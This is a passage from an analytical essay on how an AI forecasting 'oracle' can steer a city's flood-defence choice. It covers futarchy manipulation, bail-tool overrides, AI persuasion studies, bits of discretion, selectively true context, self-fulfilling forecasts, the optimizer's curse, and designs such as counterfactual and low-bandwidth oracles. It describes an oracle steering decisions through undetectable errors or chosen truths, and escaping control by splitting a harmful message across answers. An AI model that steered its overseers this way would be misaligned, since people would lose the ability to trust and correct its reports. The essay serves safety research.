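A commenter on *Practical Futarchy Setup* imagines an attack that puts little money at risk, in which someone proposes paying a DAO's funds into their own wallet. The proposer could try to raise the pass price, which is expensive, but selling in the fail market also widens the gap between the pass and fail prices. If the true value is $10.00 in both markets and the proposer forces the fail price down to $9.50, the pass price is about 5% higher and the proposal goes through. The software then cancels every trade in the fail market, including the proposer's, so the manipulation costs nothing. Other traders can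 push the fail price back up by buying the cheap tokens, but they profit only if the proposal fails.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways a proposer could raise the pass price above the fail price without adding equivalent value. It concludes that markets like MetaDAO's can't run safely without people who screen the proposals. Screening brings back the human step and creates a new danger, because reviewers could let their own harmful proposals through and block other people's.

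People also make many of the choices around the markets. Alea Research reports that a DAO's own team decides how long trading lasts, how large the price gap must be and how much money the markets must hold. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) found that MetaDAO also relied on "benevolent dictators", people who could act without a market decision on each step. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may decide a futarchy's exact form and built-in values, even when the members approve it in a routine vote.

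Once a proposal reaches the market, however, the prices are binding, regardless of who set them. An AI system that traded well enough to move the prices would therefore have as much control over the result as the oracle has over the city's flood defences.

### Reasons to pass over the top forecast

Most users care about more than one outcome. New York law requires judges to aim to secure the defendant's return to court, but it also lists many other factors for them to consider, and the scoring tool leaves some of these out. Changes to the law in 2022 added the defendant's history with firearms and whether the alleged crime involved serious harm. A judge might therefore accept the tool's forecast completely and still refuse simple release. If Scheme 3 cost half as much as Scheme 1, the city might likewise weigh the savings against the forecasts and accept a three-point lower chance of staying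 dry.

Users may also think, often wrongly, that they have information the machine lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm when they did so. Most made overrides that were no better than random. Goh and colleagues found one likely reason in New York, where judges gave extra weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the tool had already taken into account.

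*Man and machine* describes research in which a minority of judges had useful knowledge and outperformed the algorithm. They were less likely to release people when the case had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which are a poor predictor of whether someone will cause trouble before trial. Human discretion gives a machine less control over decisions, but it often makes those decisions worse.

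In early findings from Utrecht University's pilot study *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions*, participants trusted cybersecurity advice less when they were told it came from an AI than when they were told the same advice came from a human adviser. Luettgau and colleagues saw no sign of such an aversion among their chatbot users, although they measured what people reported doing rather than whom they trusted.

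The law can also make it easier or harder to depart from a forecast. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. They would probably have overridden it less often if they had needed to write a page of justification, or if they had been personally liable for doing so.

### Reasons to follow it

Fear of blame can lead people to follow a forecast even when no law requires it. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail killed a person. The calls came partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. A councillor who votes for Scheme 3 takes a similar risk if the river floods and everyone knows that Scheme 1 had the better number in the published table. The oracle's table could then work like a recommendation, even though nobody wrote it as one.

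Kentucky's judges decided bail in a few minutes and went against the recommendation about half the time, even though time pressure should also make people follow recommendations more often by limiting independent analysis.

A good track record also hasn't always led judges to follow a tool more often. Researchers have validated New York's tool twice, yet judges across the city followed its release recommendations slightly less often between 2021 and 2023. In Queens, the share they followed in violent felony cases fell from 38% to 27%. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that judges in Virginia, who received risk scores for sentencing, also used them less over time.

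Courts may be a poor guide here, because a court doesn't lose business to a rival that makes better use of its forecasts, as an insurer or an investment firm might. If competitors that act on the top forecast consistently earn more, a firm that keeps overriding it will come under pressure to stop. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the studies of judges can't test it.

The text around a forecast may matter more than any of these. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by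 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and included four world champions.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

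The effect extended to donations. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The conditions favoured the AI in some ways. It was instructed to persuade, the participants were paid volunteers, and all the exchanges were in text between strangers. The quality of an argument may also matter more in other settings. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified.

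An oracle that prints only eight probabilities can't present 37 claims. But if the city asks why Scheme 1 gets 0.62, a good answer will consist of facts about rainfall, soil and concrete, and in these experiments a stream of factual claims persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether explanations have the same effect when nobody has told the AI to persuade.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring when people can reconsider, as voters can at the next election, but less so for a flood scheme, where the effect only has to last until the council signs the contract.

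## How many bits of influence the answers carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who learns which of two doors hides a prize gains one bit. With eight doors it takes three bits, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of remaining doors, from eight to four to two to one. Picking one option out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, the number of times $N$ must be halved to reach one.

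Bits can also measure how far an oracle's answers narrow down what the city builds, and how much of that narrowing the oracle could have changed. The second amount is often much smaller.

### From eight schemes to one

Before the oracle answers, the city might build any of eight schemes. Afterward, the max rule leaves one, so the answers supply at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of selection. With 1,024 schemes, the maximum would be 10 bits, so asking 128 times as many questions raises it by only seven bits.

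Bits add up faster over separate decisions. If the city makes $T$ decisions, each from a menu of $N$ options, the answers supply up to $T \log_2 N$ bits. Ten yearly choices among eight options supply up to 30 bits, the number needed to pick one ten-year programme from all $8^{10} = 2^{30}$ possibilities.

These maximums hold however much the oracle writes. Call the report $R$ and the city's action $A$. The mutual information between them is the amount by which seeing the report reduces an observer's uncertainty about the action:

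$$I(R;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid R) \le H(A) \le \log_2 N$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about which scheme the city will build before anyone has seen the report, and $H(A \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Uncertainty about a choice among $N$ options can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits, so the report can't remove more than that, however long it is. A table of eight forecasts, each given to two decimal places, has about 11 quadrillion possible forms, or 53 bits. The max rule maps each table to one of eight actions, so at most three of the 53 bits affect which scheme the city builds. The rest may matter in other ways, for instance to an insurer who reads the same table.

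Three bits is also an upper limit, reached only if every scheme seemed equally likely beforehand to come top. Suppose the engineers were already 90% sure that Scheme 1 would win and thought the other seven equally likely. The table would supply only 0.75 bits on average. If they had been certain, and right, it would have supplied none, although the city would still have built the scheme with the best forecast.

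### A city that sometimes ignores the table

People often pass over the top forecast, which lowers the count. Say the city takes the top scheme 75% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all eight, and that each scheme was equally likely to come top. The random pick sometimes lands on the top scheme too, so the city builds it with probability

$$0.75 + \frac{0.25}{8} = 0.78125,$$

and builds each of the other seven with probability 0.03125. Someone who has read the table still faces 1.37 bits of uncertainty about what the city will do, which leaves 1.63 bits of selection out of three.

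| How often the city deliberately takes the top scheme | Chance that it builds the top scheme | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 3.00 |
| 90% | 91% | 2.33 |
| 75% | 78% | 1.63 |
| 50% | 56% | 0.78 |
| 25% | 34% | 0.23 |
| Never | 12.5% | 0 |

A city that follows the forecasts three times in four loses nearly half of the selection, because it could choose any of the schemes when it doesn't follow them.

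The calculation assumes that the departures are random. A city that always built the scheme with the worst forecast would still receive the full three bits, because mutual information measures how much the city's action depends on the table, and here the table would determine it entirely.

### Best of eight, seen from outside

AI developers use a different formula for a process that looks much the same. A language model writes $N$ answers to one request, another program scores them, and the developers keep the answer with the highest score. They call this best-of-$N$ sampling. To describe its effect they usually quote the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In bits, the usual expression is

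$$\log_2 N - \frac{N-1}{N}\log_2 e.$$

For eight answers this gives 1.74 bits instead of three, and for 1,024 answers 8.56 instead of ten.

The missing bits come from a different starting point. Suppose the engineers produce schemes of varying quality, and each possible scheme has a rank $u$ between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with a random scheme equally likely to have any rank. The best of $N$ random schemes tends to rank high, with probability density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average base-2 logarithm of that density, which is $\log_2 N$ plus $(N-1)$ times the average of $\log_2 u$. For the best of $N$ draws, the average of $\log_2 u$ is $-\tfrac{1}{N}\log_2 e$, which gives the formula $\log_2 N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}\log_2 e$.

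Someone who has the menu and hears that Scheme 1 won learns which of eight known schemes the city will build, which is worth three bits. This figure measures how much the answers decided between the options on the menu. The divergence applies to someone who has never seen the menu and knows only the engineers' usual work. That person learns that the city will build something near the top of what its engineers can produce, but not what it is. The divergence therefore measures how unusual the winner is compared with a single scheme from the same engineers.

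The formula can overstate even the divergence it is meant to measure. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it gives an upper limit, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. As the number of draws grows, the better output becomes almost certain and the true divergence approaches one bit, while the formula rises without limit. With eight draws, the true figure is 0.96 bits and the formula gives 1.74. The formula is accurate only when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. If the engineers knew only two designs, they would fill an eight-line menu with repeats, and the city would gain little by choosing among them.

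The full $\log_2 N$ still limits how much any one output's probability can rise. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound for a family of divergences that differ in how much weight they put on the outputs whose probability rises most. At the extreme end of the family, where only the largest rise counts, the bound is $\log_2 N$. Taking the best of eight can therefore make a scheme at most eight times as likely as before.

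### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky proposed a broader measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way of counting them. Take the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and the optimization power in bits is

$$\log_2\frac{\text{all outcomes}}{\text{outcomes at least as good}}.$$

If we rate the choice among the eight schemes, building Scheme 1 scores $\log_2(8/1) = 3$ bits, building Scheme 3 scores $\log_2(8/3) = 1.42$ bits, and building Scheme 8 scores zero, because every scheme is at least as good. We can instead rate the outcome ten years later. A random scheme would keep the city dry about 47% of the time, so a dry decade scores only 1.09 bits, and a flooded one scores zero. Yudkowsky allows for both uses. He writes that with good enough knowledge of the consequences, one can rate a plan against the other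 possible plans instead of rating the final outcome.

Either way, the result depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, includes a default distribution, which describes what would happen with no action or with some default action. If the council would have picked Scheme 1 half the time without any help, picking it scores one bit.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure seems to depend more on the size of the problem than on anything else. For example, if the city adds eight absurd schemes to its menu, such as a wall of straw, it still builds Scheme 1, but its score rises from three bits to four. Mutual information avoids this problem because nobody expected the absurd schemes to come top, so ruling them out adds no information. It is the better measure of influence, as opposed to achievement.

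### Selection without discretion

If an oracle had to print the eight true probabilities for someone who could check them, it could print only one table, so it would have no room to favour an action. Its answers would still supply up to three bits of selection, but the river and the walls would determine all of those bits.

Bits of discretion measure how much of the answers' influence the answerer controls. If the answerer could make any of $k$ different schemes win without being caught in an error, it has $\log_2 k$ bits of discretion. It has zero bits when only one scheme can win and three when all eight can, in which case it in effect chooses the city's flood defences.

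Bits of influence measure how far an oracle could change the choice through its answers, though an oracle that could change it a great deal may never do so. Why it might do so depends largely on how people train and score it. Arguments about oracles tend to confuse influence with selection. The fact that the answers settled the choice shows selection, but whether the oracle could have settled it differently depends on details that are easy to overlook.

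### Errors too small to catch

Suppose nobody would notice an error of up to 0.02 in any forecast. The oracle can then make Scheme 2 win by printing 0.60 for Scheme 1 instead of 0.62, and 0.62 for Scheme 2 instead of 0.60. It can also make Scheme 3 win by printing 0.61 for it and 0.60 for Scheme 1. It can't make Scheme 4 win, because that forecast would reach only 0.57. Three schemes can win, so the oracle has $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of discretion, more than half of the three bits that the table supplies.

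In general, the oracle can make a scheme win if the gap between its true chance and the best scheme's is less than twice the error that would go unnoticed in a single forecast, since the oracle can raise the forecast for that scheme and lower the forecast for the best one.

| Error that passes unnoticed | Schemes that can win | Bits of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 1.58 |
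| 0.04 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 0.08 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 0.22 | 8 | 3.00 |

(At 0.01 the oracle can bring Schemes 1 and 2 level at 0.61, but the city then builds whichever comes first on the list.)

An error of 0.02 is very hard to detect. To measure a success rate of about 0.6 to within two percentage points either way, an auditor would need the results of roughly 2,400 similar schemes, each after ten years of weather, and the city will have the result of only one.

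However, when the oracle steers the city from Scheme 1 to Scheme 3, the result is only three percentage points worse on the city's own outcome measure, and errors of 0.02 could never make it more than four points worse. This limit doesn't apply to anything the measure leaves out. If Scheme 3 sends water into the villages downstream and Scheme 1 doesn't, an error that nobody could detect determines whether the villages flood.

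The oracle therefore has the most discretion when the top schemes are close, which is also when it can do the least harm by the city's own standard. A city that worried about this could treat all schemes within four points of the top as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as cost. The oracle would then no longer decide which of the tied schemes wins, although errors could still move a scheme into or out of the tied group.

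### Branches that leave something open

In the epidemic example, a forecaster could be right by giving a separate forecast for each action. Hudson points out that this works only if the question names the action specifically enough. In his example, a professor asks for forecasts of how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several nearby restaurants. The questions name the restaurants but not the dishes. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there, which could well make the forecast come true.

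The city's schemes have the same gap. Suppose each of the eight could be built in four ways, with a high or low wall and a full or minimal maintenance contract. There are then 32 possible actions, and picking one takes five bits. The table of eight forecasts settles three of these bits. Officials settle the other two after reading the table, which may affect their choices. For example, a council committed to a scheme might see a gloomy forecast for it and decide that full maintenance would waste money. The count of three bits under the max rule leaves out this influence.

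One remedy is a finer menu. Asking 32 questions brings the two stray bits into the table, so the true answers determine them along with the rest. Very fine menus are long, but Hudson shows that a user need not compare every pair of entries. The user splits the menu in half, asks for a forecast for each half, keeps the better half and repeats. Each round settles one bit, so 32 actions take five rounds and 1,024 take ten. In the restaurant example, the professor could ask first about cuisines, then about restaurants and finally about dishes. Hudson also describes a shortcut that needs only one comparison. A predictor first forecasts which action the user will take, and the user then compares that action with all the others as a group.

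Both methods rely on Hudson's system of scoring rival predictors against each other. Without it, an early answer could steer the later ones. A forecast for half a menu is also a forecast about what the user will pick from that half, so it raises the same difficulty as the city's reservoir. Also, no menu describes an action completely. Hudson claims that any division of the options reduces a prediction's influence, not that it can reduce it to zero.

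### A prosecutor who never lies

An answerer that makes no errors can still have discretion if it may decide which truths people learn. In the best-known model of this, from the economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both. A prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge and the prosecutor know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

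The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly. With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases.

The prosecutor can do better with a less revealing investigation. The prosecutor's best choice is one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to the 30 who are guilty and to 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who hears "guilty" knows that the chance of guilt is one half, and in the model a judge convicts at even odds. The prosecutor therefore gets 60 convictions, even though nobody has lied and the judge knew throughout how the investigation worked.

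Influence and information can differ widely when both are measured in bits. A fully revealing investigation would give the judge 0.88 bits about the defendant's guilt. The prosecutor's version gives only 0.28 bits about guilt but 0.97 bits of selection, because the judge's verdict follows the report in every case and splits 60 to 40. The judge gains nothing from the report, since following it produces the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as acquitting everyone.

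The city's table is fairly well protected against this because the city chose the eight questions and the oracle must answer each one. The protection weakens if the oracle may add context. Suppose that wet and dry decades are equally likely, and that Scheme 1 has a 0.44 chance of success in a wet decade and a 0.80 chance in a dry one, for an average of 0.62. Scheme 3 has a 0.59 chance in both. The oracle could truthfully add that Scheme 3 is much safer than Scheme 1 in a wet decade, or that Scheme 1 is much safer in a dry one. If the city hears only one of these statements, it may well act on it.

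The oracle differs from the prosecutor in two ways that probably give it more room to steer. The prosecutor commits to a method before seeing any results, and the judge understands that method perfectly, whereas an oracle may choose its remarks after working everything out, and the council doesn't know how it chooses them. An economist who applied the model to persuasive AI in a forum post, *bayesian persuasion*, pointed out that the model requires listing every state the world might be in, which will be impossible in most real cases. The prosecutor example is more useful as proof that honesty doesn't rule out steering than as a way to calculate how much steering occurs.

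### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also help cause the outcome it describes. Suppose private funders will join Scheme 8 only if the oracle gives it at least a 0.5 chance of success. Its chance is 0.8 with their money and 0.2 without it, the figure in the original table.

If the oracle prints 0.2, the funders stay away, so the forecast is correct and the city builds Scheme 1. If it prints 0.8, the funders join, so the forecast is again correct and the city builds Scheme 8. No other figure would be right. A forecast of 0.5, for example, would bring in the funders and raise the true chance to 0.8.

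The oracle can therefore choose between two correct tables, and a different scheme wins in each. This gives it one bit of discretion without any error, which even an exact audit could not remove. If errors of 0.02 also go unnoticed, the oracle can make any one of Schemes 1, 2, 3 and 8 win, which raises its discretion to two bits.

A rule to "tell the truth" doesn't help here, because both tables satisfy it. Asking conditional questions doesn't help either, because every question on the city's menu is already conditional. The forecast affects the funders directly, before the city has chosen anything. This discretion need not be bad for the city. With Scheme 8 and the funders, the city has an 80% chance of staying dry, 18 percentage points better than its best chance otherwise.

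A forecast can strongly affect events even when the forecaster has no choice about what to predict. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was made public, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Publishing it raises the profit by 75%, but an oracle that must be right can choose between forecasts only when more than one would come true.

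A question can have far more than two correct answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the forecast chance whenever the forecast is between one quarter and three quarters, so every forecast in that range is correct. An answerer that always said 0.75 would push the marker about 50 places to the right in 100 steps, and one that always said 0.25 would push it about 50 places to the left, with every forecast from both being correct.

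Letting an oracle choose its own wording adds to the problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may then choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true. Someone who asks about future dangers usually wants a warning that leads people to prevent them instead.

### Choosing between two true answers

One solution is to fix in advance which of the correct answers counts. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual" oracle, which answers as if nobody would read the answer. They hide a small share of its answers from everyone and reward the oracle only for its accuracy on those hidden answers. In the experiment with the companies, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts. It stayed high on published ones, because the network kept predicting what profits would have been if nobody had seen the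 forecast.

Such an oracle would give Scheme 8 a forecast of 0.2. It would have no discretion over the funders, but the city would never find out about the 80% chance.

Bengio and colleagues take another route in their latest design for the goal-free Scientist AI. They train the predictor to answer questions about the effects of announcing a given forecast. A forecast $q$ is then acceptable if the predictor would still give it after allowing for its announcement:

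$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{ someone announces } q)$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's estimate, $y$ is the outcome and $x$ is the situation. For Scheme 8, both 0.2 and 0.8 satisfy the equation. In other cases no forecast satisfies it, as with the epidemic in which every single forecast proved wrong. The system may then announce the figure that comes closest.

When several forecasts qualify, a "scaffold" of ordinary program code around the predictor, rather than the predictor itself, chooses one. It uses explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a designated harm. The scaffold withholds a forecast if announcing it would raise the odds of the harm too far above what they would be if the system gave no answer.

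If the city names major flood damage as the harm, the scaffold announces 0.8, because the chance of damage is then 20% instead of 38%. If the city names flooding in the downstream villages and Scheme 8 makes that more likely, the scaffold announces 0.2 or nothing. The predictor is the same in both cases, so the bit of discretion now belongs to whoever writes the criteria.

That is an improvement, since a council can read a written rule and argue about it, which it can't do with the workings of a neural network. But the scaffold compares harms using the predictor's own estimates, so an error there can still change the choice. Somebody also has to specify the right harm, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an important and very difficult question that they don't resolve. Their paper is a theoretical argument about how such a system should behave, so the city would still need someone to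 build one.

### What a single bit can decide

Bits measure how much an answer narrows a choice, not how much the choice matters. Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a switch with two positions, one of which saves the world and the other destroys it. Setting that switch takes one bit, fewer than the ten needed to choose one of 1,024 shades of paint for the flood wall.

A small answer can also put to use a great deal of work that other people have already done. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) concludes that there is no limit to how many bits of control over the world a single bit of information can make possible. Suppose the engineers have narrowed the billion possible ten-year programmes down to two, and ask the oracle which is better. Its answer supplies one bit. The programme that the city then carries out is one in a billion, which amounts to 30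 bits of selection, and the engineers supplied 29 of them. The oracle's share is tiny, but if one of the two programmes would end with a burst dam, its answer can decide whether the dam bursts.

Some dangers, though, do depend on the size of the answer. A long message can contain an argument, a threat or computer code, which a single "yes" can't. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this in their second design. They assume the worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that wants above all to escape human control and could do so if it were free to write anything. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle may only choose from a fixed list of answers that people believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". Otherwise, the designers estimate how long a message must be to do harm and keep every answer shorter than that.

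The city could get close to this by asking only for the number of the best scheme. That answer carries three bits, while the full table could carry 53. But the city would lose the figures it could have checked against its engineers' estimates, and the narrowest answer, "Scheme 1", also looks the most like a recommendation.

Even with a short answer, the oracle can influence the outcome by what it picks from the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to ask questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle speaks. Asking which scheme is best fails this test, because Scheme 1 is best if the oracle stays silent, but Scheme 8 becomes best if the oracle names it and the funders respond. They regard questions like this as the worst kind to ask, because the oracle can make an unlikely result likely by naming it.

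They also suggest a way to check an answer when nobody will see how the alternatives would have turned out. If the oracle picks the most promising research project from a list, its users can fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. A research funder could afford to do this, but a city could hardly build a second set of flood defences for comparison.

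Safe answers may also become dangerous in combination. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 messages that the halves can form. The two oracles could each supply half of a harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow such splitting only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. They also require an oracle that optimizes only the reward for its next answer, since otherwise it could spread a harmful message over many innocent ones.

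The city's yearly choices carry three bits each, well within a five-bit limit, but over ten years they add up to 30 bits. Each answer is a forecast about ten years of floods, so nobody can verify the first one until the city has made all ten choices.

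## How picking the top forecast magnifies honest errors

An oracle with no discretion can still mislead the city, because its forecasts will contain errors and a rule that takes the highest forecast tends to pick one that is too high.

A more dramatic version of this problem is familiar in planning and learning systems. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions simulated creatures, trained to swim or move about, that gained free energy by exploiting errors in how the simulation handled collisions. The search for high-scoring behaviour had found places where the score was wrong. The city has no such agent, only an honest predictor and the max rule, but the max rule also searches for high scores.

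### Eight schemes that are equally good

Suppose all eight schemes have the same true chance of success, 0.50. The oracle's forecasts are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two thirds fall between 0.40 and 0.60. The highest of the eight forecasts will average 0.64, so if the city picks that scheme, it will on average expect a 64% chance of staying dry when the true chance is 50%.

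Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Overestimated actions are more likely to be picked, so the picked action's forecast is too high on average even when the forecasts as a group are not. A reader of a later blog post about the effect compared it to bidding for a building contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

The size of the effect follows from the fact that the highest of $N$ forecasts is below some value only if all $N$ of them are. For equally good options with errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average overstatement is

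$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, N\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\varphi(z)\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The integral is about 1.42 for eight options and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Schemes on the menu | Average forecast for the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
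| 8 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

Equal options are the worst case, but the curse does not depend on them. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Call the scheme with the highest forecast $w$ and the truly best scheme $b$, and write $\hat p$ for a forecast and $p$ for a true chance. Then

$$\hat p_w - p_w \;\ge\; \hat p_w - p_b \;\ge\; \hat p_b - p_b.$$

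The first step holds because no scheme is truly better than $b$, and the second because no forecast is higher than the winner's. The last term is the error in the forecast for $b$. Nobody selected that forecast for being high, so its error averages zero. The winner's average error therefore can't be below zero.

Differences between the options reduce the overstatement more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2006 paper simulated three options separated by equal gaps and put the overstatement at 0.22 standard deviations when the gaps were one standard deviation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in the simulation and raised that figure to 0.54. With gaps of this size, the best option is picked 73% of the time. With gaps of two standard deviations, it is picked 92% of the time, and the overstatement is still 0.21.

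The chances for the city's actual schemes range from 0.62 down to 0.20. If the forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winning scheme's forecast averages about 0.70, but its true chance averages about 0.59. The city then builds Scheme 1 only a third of the time.

Errors that all the forecasts share do less harm to the comparison. If the oracle underestimates rainfall, it will overrate every scheme, perhaps by about the same amount, and the ranking will hardly change. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each of which an analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overrated 75% of the time, and the analyst will then pick an overrated one. If the errors always match, the chosen option is overrated only half the time, and the average overstatement is zero. For the eight equal schemes,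 if three quarters of the error variance is common to all of them, the overstatement falls from 0.14 to 0.07. The shared error can still make every forecast in the table badly wrong.

### Good choices with disappointing results

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the blog post mentioned above, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is the optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. The city's figures support this. The winner's forecast is about 11 percentage points too high, but the city loses only three points compared with always building Scheme 1. This is because when Scheme 1 doesn't have the top forecast, Scheme 2 or 3 usually does, and both are nearly as good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomised experiments, states the distinction precisely: the loss from choosing wrongly depends only on which option someone picks, not on its estimate.

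A longer menu can also leave the city better off while making the winning forecast less accurate. Suppose that the schemes' true chances vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the forecast errors have the same standard deviation. With eight schemes, the winner's forecast averages 0.70 and its true chance averages 0.60. With a hundred, the forecast averages 0.85 and the true chance 0.68. The longer menu nearly doubles the overstatement but raises the winner's average true chance by eight percentage points.

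Comparing the winner's forecast with a figure that was not picked for being the highest can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the city's existing defences have a chance of 0.60, based on a long record. The winning new scheme, with a forecast of 0.70, appears to justify the expense, but by the earlier calculation its true chance is about 0.59. A council that relies on 0.70 might also cut its emergency budget or tell residents that they no longer need insurance. Requiring a proposal to beat the status quo by a margin, as MetaDAO does, offers some protection, but a margin that suits eight proposals will be too small for a thousand.

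### Shrinking the forecasts

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with a prior estimate, meaning what one would have expected before seeing the forecast. They call this "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest case, with normal distributions, the adjusted forecast is

$$\text{prior} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{forecast} - \text{prior}),$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true chances and $\sigma$ that of the errors. If both are 0.1 and the prior is 0.50, each forecast moves halfway back, so 0.70 becomes 0.60. If the prior is right, the curse disappears.

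When all the forecasts are equally reliable and have the same prior, shrinking them changes the outcome the city expects but not its choice of what to build, because every forecast moves towards the prior by the same fraction. When they differ in reliability, the top option can change. For example, a conventional wall might have a forecast of 0.62 with an error of 0.05, and a new kind of floating barrier a forecast of 0.70 with an error of 0.2. After shrinking towards the same prior, the wall's forecast is 0.60 and the barrier's is 0.54, so the city would choose the wall.

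Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get the probabilities that the method needs. The forecasts themselves can supply some of this information. Gelman and two co-authors, like Smith and Winkler, used hierarchical Bayesian models, which can estimate the prior from the whole set of options. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.14 and their errors have one of 0.1, the true chances must have a standard deviation of about 0.1, since variances add. If the forecasts vary by no more than the errors would explain, the schemes are probably about equal and the city should largely ignore the ranking. But eight forecasts give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the size of the errors has to be estimated separately. For ten-year floods, a reliable record of past errors would take decades to collect.

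A sceptical prior also undervalues options that really are exceptional. If the floating barrier truly has a 0.80 chance and the oracle forecasts exactly that, the adjustment lowers the forecast to 0.56, below the figure for the wall.

A good forecaster might make these adjustments before reporting anything. If the oracle's 0.70 already fully accounts for how unreliable its evidence is, schemes rated 0.70 will succeed 70% of the time, even among the winners, and the city has nothing to correct. But that accuracy may not extend to the unusual options that win. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, and the analysts split their sample as a precaution, yet the treatment that looks best has no effect. Optimizing led them to choose from a region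 with little data, where the model was much less accurate than its overall record suggested. The example is stylised, but ordinary linear regression can behave similarly when there are many variables. An oracle that has learned from thousands of walls and three floating barriers could have an excellent overall record and still greatly overestimate the fourth barrier's chance of success.

### Exact forecasts that leave something out

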